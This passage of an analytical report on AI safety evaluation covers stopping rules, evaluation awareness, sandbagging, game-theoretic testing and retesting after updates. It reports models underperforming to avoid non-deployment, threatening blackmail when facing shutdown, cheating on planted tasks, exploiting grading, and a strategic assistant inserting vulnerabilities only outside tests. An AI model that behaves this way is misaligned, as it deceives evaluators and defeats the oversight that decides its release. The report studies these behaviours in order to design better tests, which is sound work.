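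Backward induction quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. With ten kinds of test and two possible results for each, a plan ten tests deep has about 10 trillion branches. A common shortcut is to look only one test ahead and stop if that test is worth less than it costs. In the release example, this rule stops testing before the first trial, since no single trial could change the decision. Even if she were given 300 clean trials for free, she would still stop under this rule. Testing appears worthwhile only if she looks at least 341 trials ahead. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) acknowledges the same flaw in its own one-step rule.

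The simplest remedy is to value whole batches of different sizes, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 trials. The two smaller batches have a negative net value, but the net value is 0.24 for 400 trials and 0.39 for 800, so she should start testing. She can still stop at the first failure. If several kinds of test are available, she can write down a few complete plans, including their stopping rules, and use her ensemble to simulate each one from start to finish. This may not find the best plan, but it avoids rejecting a useful series of tests because its first step achieves nothing.

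Looking one trial ahead works well once a run of clean trials has made release the better choice. If p is then the probability that the system is unsafe, the next trial has a p/100 chance of revealing a failure and so preventing a loss of 100. The trial is therefore worth p, and she should stop testing when p falls below the price of 0.0005. This happens after 619 clean trials, the same answer as backward induction gives.

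*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) describes a check that requires no lookahead. Stopping is certainly right once even perfect information would be worth less than the cost of the next observation. This check never stops a test too early, but it can stop one very late. In the release example, following it could take the evaluator to 1,077 clean trials, 458 more than she should run.

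## Systems that recognise a test

Every stopping rule above treats a clean trial as evidence of how the system would behave in use. That evidence is weaker if the system can tell that it is in a test and acts differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. (Figures in this section that are not credited to a source are own calculations.)

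### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes the system's behaviour. Mentions of the test are easy to count, but they don't reliably show such a change, because a system may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as it would have anyway.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces reasoning by Claude 3.7 during a test whose documentation said that a high biology score would prevent the model's deployment. The model first planned to give enough wrong answers to stay below 50%. Then it reasoned that the real test might be whether it followed instructions regardless of the consequences, and it submitted the correct answers. Its score was undistorted even though it recognised the test and said so.

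A system can also behave differently in tests without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted to weed out digital organisms that replicated quickly, but checked the replication rate only during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes. Selection favoured organisms that happened to slow down during the checks, although none of them reasoned about being checked. Training could have a similar effect on a language model.

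The main worry is that a system will hide an ability on a capability test, which lowers its score, or behave better than usual on a behaviour test, which raises its score. Either way, a dangerous system looks safer than it is. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report considers both possibilities. Models might underperform on dangerous-capability tests because people instruct them to, or of their own accord, for example to improve their chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. The overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes such a case from tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model named Apollo and another evaluator, METR, in its reasoning, and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment.

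Recognition can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a benchmark of difficult web searches and decrypted the answers. Its score then overstated its ability to search, although decrypting them showed a different ability. On behaviour tests, a model might do something harmful because it takes the scenario for fiction. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) that one open model, Qwen2-7B, complied with harmful requests 30 percentage points more often when they were described as hypothetical. An evaluator who sees a failure in an obviously artificial scenario should therefore try to reproduce it in a more realistic one before treating it as proof that the system is unsafe.

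### What recognition does to a clean run

Suppose that an unsafe system in the release example recognises each trial as a test with probability one half, independently of the others, and behaves well whenever it does. Its failure rate in the test is then 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 100, and the break-even point rises from 321 trials to 643. The best plan now has about 1,060 trials, and its net value falls from 0.45 to 0.17. In general, if the system recognises a share r of the trials, the evaluator needs about 1/(1 − r) times as many, but each clean trial still gives some evidence that the system is safe.

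The outcome is very different if the system recognises the whole campaign at once. This could happen because all the trials share a cue, such as an unusual set of tools or a style of writing that real users don't have. Let q be the probability that an unsafe system recognises the whole campaign and behaves well throughout because of it. Then

likelihood ratio of a clean run = q + (1 − q) × 0.99^n

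The evaluator needs a ratio of at most 1/25 (0.04). As the number of trials n grows, the ratio approaches q but never falls below it, so if q is 0.04 or more, a clean run can never justify releasing the system.

| q | Clean trials needed for release | Most that any number of trials can be worth | Net value of the best fixed-length plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 321 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 348 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
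| 0.02 | 388 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 456 | 0.20 | Negative |
| 0.05 | No number is enough | 0 | Negative |

Each percentage point of q lowers the trials' maximum value by 0.2. Above a q of about 2.3%, no fixed-length plan is worth its cost, although a clean run could still justify release at a q of up to 4%. At a q of 5%, more trials of the same kind are worth nothing, even if they are free. The same was true when one percentage point of the ensemble's weight went to an unsafe member that passes everything.

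The number of trials needed rises only slowly with q until q reaches a limit, where the number becomes infinite, so a planner may not notice how close she is to that limit. With a q of 0.02, a clean run of 597 trials leaves a 0.56% probability that the system is unsafe. Almost nine tenths of that probability comes from systems that recognised the campaign, and further trials cannot reduce that part.

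The limit also applies to capability tests. If a dangerous system has probability q of answering just as a safe one would, then every possible result is at least q times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one. No choice of items or stopping rule can bring the likelihood ratio below q.

A second campaign can add information if the system might not recognise it. Suppose two teams build separate campaigns, neither of which could justify release on its own, and an unsafe system has a 10% chance of recognising each. If recognising one is independent of recognising the other, the system has only a 1% chance of recognising both. But the independence is doubtful, because a system that is good at spotting one team's tests is probably good at spotting another's. Muse Spark, for example, identified two evaluators by name.

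### What the published measurements count

None of the published figures on evaluation awareness is an estimate of q, although some look like one.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic obtained the figure. An automated audit puts the model through many scenarios. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity then reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more. It was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

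This measure covers recognition and some effect on behaviour, so it is closer to q than a count of spoken remarks. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. A choice shaped by suspicion could be a refusal, a joke about the scenario or an extra check. The figure also counts transcripts, whereas q concerns whole campaigns. If an unsafe system recognised 43% of trials independently and behaved well in those, the evaluator in the release example would need 564 clean trials instead of 321. If instead it had a 43% chance of recognising every trial, she could learn very little from testing.

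The UK AI Security Institute measured recognition and spoken awareness separately for two earlier models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures from an Anthropic system card. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted in 11.0% of interactions, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%, so counting only unprompted remarks would have suggested that awareness was declining. The recognition rates may be too high, because a question about testing could prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working.

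Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, to judge whether each of 500 chat transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in an earlier study. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores by 0.05 to 0.17, and a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

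Some of this apparent awareness was only recognition of a benchmark's format. When Nayan and colleagues varied the format and purpose of prompts separately, the best score fell to 0.622 and some of the stronger models dropped to about 0.5. Those models labelled almost anything in a benchmark's format as a test, even when it was meant for real use. An evaluator might fool such a model by changing the format. But these models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest systems.

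How often a system recognises a test also means little unless we know how often it wrongly suspects one in real use. Donnelly and colleagues measured how often the open model Qwen3.5-27B voiced a suspicion that someone was evaluating it. It did so on 14.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, but also on 9.5% of the real conversations in WildChat. Some WildChat users were trying to break a chatbot's rules, so their messages can resemble tests. If a system suspects a test equally often in tests and in real use, and reacts the same way in both, its suspicion doesn't distort the comparison between them.

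The most important difference is that q describes unsafe systems. A safe system in the release example would pass whether or not it recognised the test, so its awareness doesn't affect the result. The published rates come from particular models whose safety is in question, and nobody knows whether a more dangerous model would recognise tests more or less often. Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

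### Does recognition change much?

Sceptics can point to several experiments in which awareness had little effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues, who added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open models, or deleted such remarks, and found at most small changes in the answers. Donnelly and colleagues also cite Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied from model to model.

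Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models, and their results support the same conclusion when requests that mentioned a grader are compared with those described as a real situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader, and 12.2% of those described as real. On this evidence, either kind of warning reduces compliance, and these models' caution is not limited to tests. The effect varied widely between models, with compliance in individual models falling by as much as 44 percentage points.

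Awareness of being tested clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in one set of tests in 2025, the model showed that it suspected a test in about 13% of interactions. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some cases. The altered model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of the improvement. Anthropic suspects a harmless mechanism, in which recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent. That would be reassuring about the model's motives, but test results could still mislead evaluators, because those principles might be less prominent in real use.

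Anthropic later returned to a scenario in which a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that some earlier Claude models had threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made the threat when researchers switched off its internal patterns for ideas such as "fake" and "fictional".

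The newest evidence suggests that the effect may be growing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, then repeated it with an opening sentence identifying it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. That sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative and chose the sentence because it had been the most telling in earlier tests. The true difference between test and use could also be larger, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some runs without the sentence.

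Fable 5.2 also seemed to distinguish planted temptations from accidental ones. On the author's unfinished benchmark of planted temptations, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it exploited a scoring flaw in an ordinary coding task the author gave it, and the author's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

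Testing would still provide evidence after a reduction like the one from 34% to 7%. If an unsafe system in the release example recognised every trial and its failure rate fell in the same proportion, 1,562 clean trials would still justify release. But those trials would cost 0.78, and even perfect information is worth only 0.8, so the campaign would not be worth running.

Averages can't settle the question in either direction, because q depends on rare cases. If 5% of unsafe systems hide perfectly and the other 95% behave in tests exactly as they do in use, the average failure rate of unsafe systems in tests is 0.95 in 100 instead of 1 in 100. Almost no experiment would detect that difference, yet q would be 0.05 and no clean run could justify release. Evidence that awareness usually changes little is a reason to expect that q is well below one half, but not a reason to put it below 4%.

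### Estimating q and lowering it

The most direct way to lower q is to make tests resemble real use. Deployment simulation does this by continuing real conversations with a new model. Ivanov says his tests for scheming, called LURE, are indistinguishable from production data. In his view, it doesn't matter if a model always expects to be tested, as long as it can't tell tests from real use. This approach assumes that the evaluator has found every cue the system could use. Tests that pass a check with today's models may still contain cues that later models notice. Discarding transcripts in which the model mentions a test is a weaker safeguard, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Researchers at Anthropic chose their case studies from transcripts without such remarks, but warned that this was far from enough.

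Once a system is in use, a developer can compare its failure rates on matched sets of test tasks and real tasks. If it fails more often in real use, something about the test makes it look safer, assuming that the two sets are equally difficult and that the developer notices failures equally well in both. Recognition of the test is only one possible cause, and Williams and colleagues attributed most of their largest errors to technical mismatches instead. The main limitation is that each released system provides only one observation of whether a system recognised an entire test campaign, and the next system may be better at recognising tests.

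An advantage of intervening inside the model is that evaluators can do it before release, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Suppose q is 0.05 and the intervention would remove recognition in four out of five of the systems that would otherwise hide. That lowers q to 0.01, and 348 clean trials with the altered model would justify release. The calculation assumes that researchers have found the representations behind test recognition and that suppressing them has no other effect. If a model misbehaves after the change, it might have been hiding something, but the change might also have disrupted it generally or stopped it from recognising that the scenario is implausible. Researchers can check for general disruption by making changes of the same size in random directions. When Nayan and colleagues did this in small Gemma models, the targeted changes had effects on three other tasks that the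 random changes did not.

Researchers need to calibrate such methods on models whose flaws they already know, often called model organisms. Donnelly and colleagues cite one that Hua and colleagues trained to write code in a particular style only when it believed it was being evaluated. Steering its internal activity towards "deployment" reduced this behaviour, as expected if the method works.

Donnelly and colleagues built a harder case, in which the model's reasoning rarely mentioned tests. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on more than 160,000 invented documents about a family of models that add a certain symbol to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After the model had picked up the habit, they trained it to stop discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. They could then check each answer for the symbol to see whether the model had recognised a test.

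The researchers used these labels to check three families of methods for detecting silent awareness. One family included ten simple classifiers of internal activity, and another included 22 readouts. No method did consistently better than chance. This weakens the case for relying on internal measurements, including those behind Anthropic's 43%, although Donnelly and colleagues did not test Anthropic's full procedure. Their model added the symbol to nearly all its answers on two exam-style benchmarks, but to only 5.0% of its answers on HarmBench, a safety test, and 14.8% of those on real conversations. The study therefore provides more evidence about how models recognise exam questions than about how they recognise safety tests.

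The evaluator can also estimate q by running her whole campaign on many models that she knows to be flawed and counting how many pass. Each campaign must be long enough that a flawed model that doesn't recognise it would almost certainly fail. Suppose she starts by treating all values of q as equally likely. If she catches all of the first 23 models, her average estimate of q is 1/25, which is still too high for any clean run to justify release. If she catches all of the first 48, it is 1/50, and she needs 388 clean trials to justify release. If one of the 48 passes, the average is 1/25 again. She can use the average because the likelihood ratio is linear in q. To be 95% confident that q is below 4%, she would need 74 catches without a miss.

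These numbers depend on deliberately flawed models recognising tests and hiding their flaws as well as a system whose flaw arose by accident. They also depend on the 48 models being independent, but 48 variants of one model with one kind of flaw may be closer to a single observation. Kaur's complaint that laboratories rarely publish detection rates for their flawed models applies here too, so an outsider who reads about a test campaign that found no problems usually can't tell whether it would have caught a model known to be unsafe.

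### Testing as a game

So far q has been a fixed number. But a system that reasons about its situation might choose how to behave based on the evaluator's rules, and game theory is the usual tool for such cases. Kovařík and colleagues stress that the argument only requires the system to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, not to have real desires or understanding.

In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and will then use it 10,000 times, but only if no test reveals deliberately insecure code. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to insert vulnerabilities. A simple analysis assumes that a misaligned assistant does so in 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances. If no test reveals such code, the odds that the assistant is misaligned then fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

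A strategic assistant that could always recognise a test would write secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure code in use. An aligned and a misaligned assistant would then be equally likely to produce the clean run, so the probability of misalignment would stay at 50%. In the terms used earlier, q would be 1.

Kovařík and colleagues also describe an assistant that cannot tell tests from use or remember whether it has already passed the tests. It therefore has to choose one probability of misbehaving for every situation. It gains from release only if it sometimes misbehaves, but if it misbehaves too often, the company never releases it. The table shows its best choice under two assumptions about its goals.

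| Misaligned assistant | Rate of misbehaviour in tests | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Probability of misalignment after a clean run | Expected vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't tell, wants as many vulnerabilities as possible | 0.1% | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Can't tell, wants at least one vulnerability | 0.024% | 79% | 44% | 2.4 |
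| Recognises every test | 0 | 100% | 50% | Up to 10,000 |

If the assistant is trying to maximise the number of vulnerabilities, its best rate of misbehaviour is 1 in n + 1, where n is the number of tests. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, it would misbehave a tenth as often but still pass about 37% of the time. Longer testing therefore makes a misaligned assistant misbehave less often without making the evaluator any more confident that it is aligned. The value-of-information formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only better decisions and treats the system's behaviour as fixed.

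The value of that restraint depends on how much harm each vulnerability does. If each one does moderate damage, ten instead of a hundred may be a worthwhile improvement. If a single one could be catastrophic, the assistant in the third row is the relevant case. It has a 79% chance of passing the tests but, if released, a 91% chance of inserting at least one vulnerability, because it has ten times as many opportunities in use as in testing.

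These models are deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues present theirs as basic illustrations. The calculations in the table assume that the assistant knows how many tests there are, can misbehave at random at a rate as low as 1 in 4,000, and faces no monitoring after release. If the company would withdraw the assistant at the first vulnerability found in use, the assistant would also have more to lose from misbehaving in use. But for any system that can reason this way, the difference between the last row and the two above it depends entirely on whether the system can tell a test from real use.

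## Systems that change between tests

A system in use can also differ from the one that passed the test because something has changed since then. The calculations so far ignored this. In practice, developers update their models and train them against the failures that testing found, test tasks leak or wear out, and users get better tools and cheaper computing power. (Figures in this section that are not credited to a source are own calculations.)

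### When the developer updates the model

After a system is updated, an evaluator can still use evidence from earlier tests. She first widens her uncertainty to allow for what the update may have changed, then narrows it with the result of a new test.

Suppose the system in the release example has completed 600 trials without a failure, which puts the probability that it is unsafe at 0.0006. The evaluator believes that each update has a 0.5% chance of making a safe system unsafe, and that updates never make an unsafe system safe. If p is the probability before an update, then

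probability unsafe after the update = p + (1 − p) × 0.005

One update raises the probability to 0.0056, below the tolerated risk of 1 in 101 (about 0.0099), so release is still justified. A second update raises it to 0.0106, above the limit, so a retest is due.

Seven clean trials would bring the probability back below the limit, but by the earlier rule the evaluator should continue until it falls below 0.0005, the price of a trial, which takes 305 clean trials. She also has good reason to retest before the second update. After the first update, another trial is worth 0.0056, eleven times its price, and a retest of up to 241 trials has a net value of 0.39. A system with no test record would need 619 clean trials, so the old evidence reduces the number she needs by more than half.

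The timing of the retest depends much more on how risky each update is than on the length of the first campaign. Even if the evaluator had been certain that the original system was safe, two updates would have raised the probability to 0.00998, just above the limit of 0.00990, so a longer first campaign would not have postponed the retest.

| Chance that an update makes a safe system unsafe | Updates allowed before a retest is due |
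|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| 1 in 200 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 |

The chance that an update makes a safe system unsafe is hard to estimate from experience. An evaluator who starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior would have to see 198 harmless updates in a row before her estimate fell to 0.5%, and test each one well enough to know that it was harmless. She will usually have to rely on judgement, and her estimate should differ between updates. If an update is so large that it has a 20% chance of making a safe system unsafe, the probability that the system is unsafe returns to about 0.2 and she has to repeat the whole test campaign.

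The same two steps work for a capability threshold. If a system has an estimated ability of 2 with a standard error of 0.3, the chance that it is above a threshold of 3 is about 0.04%. If an update typically moves ability by 0.4 in either direction, the standard error grows to 0.5 (the square root of 0.3² + 0.4²) and the chance rises to 2.3%, which is too high for release. Combining this wider estimate with a new test that has a standard error of 0.3 reduces the standard error to 0.26. Since developers usually update models to make them more capable, the evaluator should normally raise her estimate in the first step as well as increase its standard error. If she uses a weighted ensemble, she changes its members before reweighting them.

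Carrying forward results on individual questions is riskier than carrying forward an overall probability and running a fresh sample of tasks. She and Lin tried the first approach with their data-analysis agent. If the agent had almost always passed or almost always failed a question over the previous seven days, they reused the usual result and ran only the other questions. When they ran about a fifth of the benchmark this way, the estimated pass rate was off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.9 for a random fifth with nothing carried forward. When they ran about two thirds, the errors were 1.5 and 0.9 points. Old results may also not hold for newer models. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

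### When the developer trains against the test's findings

A developer that learns of a failure will normally try to train it away. This may make the system safer, but it also makes the same test less informative.

Suppose an unsafe system's failures have ten separate causes, each of which produces a failure in 1 task out of 1,000. A test of 600 tasks will reveal four or five of them on average. If the developer removes every revealed cause, completely and without side effects, the system will certainly pass the same 600 tasks, because none of them triggers the remaining causes. The second run therefore provides no evidence about those causes, which still make the system fail in about 5.5 of every 1,000 tasks in use.

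A test of 600 new tasks would reveal at least one failure in this system about 96% of the time. If the developer then removed the causes revealed by that test as well, the failure rate would fall to about 0.3 in 100, and another 600 new tasks would reveal a failure about 84% of the time. Failures become rarer after each round of repairs, so later tests need more tasks to find them.

The outlook is worse if training only teaches the system to handle the tested prompts. Suppose the evaluator thinks a repair is equally likely to have removed the underlying problem or to have taught the system to handle only those prompts. A clean run on the old tasks leaves the probability that the system is unsafe at 50%, while a clean run on 600 new tasks lowers it to 0.24%.

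Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, warn that if developers keep suppressing behaviour that looks dangerous, they may end up with models that have similar dangerous capabilities but show them less readily. Existing tests would then become less sensitive over time, and falling failure rates could suggest that systems were becoming safer when they were becoming more dangerous. Bova and colleagues expect this effect but do not measure it.

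### When test tasks leak or wear out

A developer can also overfit to a test without training on its tasks. If the developer tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score will be luck. Tasks can leak into training data when someone publishes them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) says this may have happened with the public problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Leaks can make a model look more able than it is on a capability test, or safer than it is on a behaviour test.

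The usual defence is a held-out test, a set of tasks that the developer never sees. How long it stays useful depends on what the evaluator reveals about the results. Suppose she draws a fixed set of hidden tasks at random and tells the developer only whether each version passed all of them. The developer submits up to ten versions and stops at the first pass. Every answer before that is "fail", so the developer learns almost nothing about the tasks. If each version fails 1 task in 100, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is at most ten times the chance that a single version passes. The evaluator can keep that chance below 1 in 25 with 550 hidden tasks, compared with 321 for a single submission.

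If she also reveals the number of failures each time, the developer could receive any of many sequences of answers and choose its next version based on the answers so far. By the same worst-case argument, she then needs about 8,400 hidden tasks. If she reveals which tasks the system failed, the developer can train on them, so she should remove them from the hidden set.

The argument comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), which also simulates what happens without such limits. The simulated data had 10,000 attributes, and each example had one of two labels assigned at random, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst used a hidden set of 10,000 examples to check which attributes seemed to predict the labels, then built a predictor from 500 of the attributes and measured its accuracy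 on the same hidden set. The measured accuracy was over 63%.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, controls what the analyst can learn from the hidden data:

1. The analyst asks for a score, and the algorithm calculates it on both an open set of data and the hidden set.
2. If the two scores roughly agree, the algorithm returns the open score. The analyst learns only that it holds up.
3. If they differ by more than a set margin, the algorithm returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
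4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

In the simulation, this prevented the false result. When 20 of the attributes did help predict the labels, the analyst could still build a good predictor.

However, the mathematical guarantee is too weak for rare failures. The theorem requires about 100 million hidden examples to keep ten answers accurate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even with the smallest budget. An error of one point is as large as the whole failure rate of an unsafe system in the release example. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with much less data.

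*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine learning competitions in which entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so entrants can't exploit small gains that come from luck. With n test examples and k submissions, the error in the leaderboard scores grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n. Under the rules of the competition site Kaggle, which mainly limited how often entrants could submit, the error could grow with the square root of k.

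Later work refined these results. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) shows that adding randomness reduces the error for large test sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. An evaluator using the rule would therefore have to count all of a developer's teams as one entrant.

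Reusing a test does not always do much harm. When Blum and Hardt applied their rule to the submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed, because entrants had not overfitted much.

The Ladder also has a flaw for safety testing. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the Ladder relies on the principle that a researcher cares only whether a model improved on the previous best. A safety evaluator cares about the version the developer wants to release, which may be worse than an earlier one. If an update makes the system more dangerous, the Ladder still shows the old, better score. An evaluator should therefore look at the true score herself and limit only what she tells the developer. She can give the developer full details of failures on an open set of tasks, so that it can fix them, and use the hidden set for the verdict.

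### When users get better tools and larger budgets

A system can become more capable after its release even if its developer changes nothing. Language models solve hard tasks by working through many steps, and users who pay for more computing power can let them work longer. Most evaluations limit how long a model can work, usually in tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured how much such limits lower test scores. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly and summarised their earlier work when it became too long to keep in full. The table gives the average gain from the larger budgets.

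| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (benchmark points) |

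The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the usual limits were already high. But HealthBench scores barely moved even though the limit rose more than 600-fold. The study counted an attempt as successful if any of its submitted answers was correct, which assumes that someone can recognise the right one. That assumption is realistic for a cyberattack, where the attacker can see whether an exploit works, but less so for a medical question.

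The results for cybersecurity matter most for safety thresholds. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's records of ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. For the leading models on its cyber tasks, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this length from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A retest is meant to measure the difference between an old model and its successor, and a low token limit can hide part of that difference.

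Falling token prices could decide whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. It reports that success rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles. At that rate, the model in the example would cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens. A user who could afford only 2 million tokens on release day could afford 14 million once the price had halved nearly three times.

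An evaluator can anticipate much of this by testing with larger budgets than most users can afford. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,550. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget she can test, she should treat that rate as a lower bound and allow for further gains when she widens her uncertainty. AISI is working on ways to forecast such gains from cheaper runs. Better tools could also raise capability further, since McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set throughout.

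### Detecting a crossing in time

If a system's capabilities keep growing, the evaluator also needs to know how far past a threshold it could go before her tests revealed the crossing. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of this. It places dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and assigns a sensitivity to the tests at each level. A test can succeed only if the system really has the capability, so there are no false alarms, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. If the sensitivity is a constant k between the threshold and the system's true level, then

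chance of missing the crossing = e^(−k × distance above the threshold)

Their illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5. Their results imply a sensitivity of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones. When the system is one unit above the threshold, strong tests miss the crossing 14% of the time and weak tests miss it 61% of the time. By the time the system reaches level 10, weak tests have still missed it in just under 10% of cases.

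That assumes tests exist for every level. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests, weak tests miss the crossing altogether 40% of the time and strong ones about 10%. If the threshold lies well above the level where good tests end, both kinds miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Such gaps are plausible, since test builders already struggle to keep up. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that models now take only months to master evaluations meant to stay difficult for years.

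The average delay before detection can be misleading here. For weak tests, it falls from about 1.5 units of progress to 1.27 when the harder tests disappear, even though testing has become worse. It falls because the average covers only crossings that the tests eventually detect, and many late detections have become misses.

Bova and colleagues assume that results carry over whenever a system advances, so repeating an old test reveals nothing new, and only newly built tests or tests between the system's old and new levels add information. This would reduce the retesting needed, but it conflicts with evidence that newer AI models do worse on some tasks. It also leaves out updates that make a test less sensitive. They acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that they could not estimate sensitivities from published evaluations. Their model is useful mainly for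 comparing ways of arranging tests, and its figures are not estimates of real detection rates.

These causes of change require retests at different times. Repeating automated evaluations for every new model, as OpenAI's framework allows, works for changes the developer makes. That schedule alone does not cover better tools or cheaper computing, which can push an unchanged model over a threshold between releases. An evaluator who has measured how success rises with the budget can decide in advance the token price at which she will review the release.

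## Dividing a budget among different kinds of test

Retests and first tests draw on the same limited budget, and an evaluator can spend it in very different ways. She can ask the system questions, set it tasks to carry out with tools, hire people to attack it, or measure how much it helps human volunteers. She can also inspect its internal activity, or release it to a few users and watch what happens. (Figures in this section that are not credited to a source are own calculations.)

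### What each kind of test costs and can settle

Automated tests are cheap to run. *Risky-Bench* (2026) ran about 1,000 tasks on each of seven AI agents and estimated the model fees at $50 to $500 per agent. Its token counts and prices imply a wider range, from about $25 to $1,050, but even the higher figure is about a dollar per task.

Realistic tests can cost far more, mainly because of waiting. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store. Building and submitting the app took about 45 minutes and cost $25. Checking for ten days whether Apple had finished its review cost about $975. People also had to step in five times, mostly because of Apple's rules or a software crash. At $1,000 each, the 321 clean trials in the original release example would cost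 $321,000.

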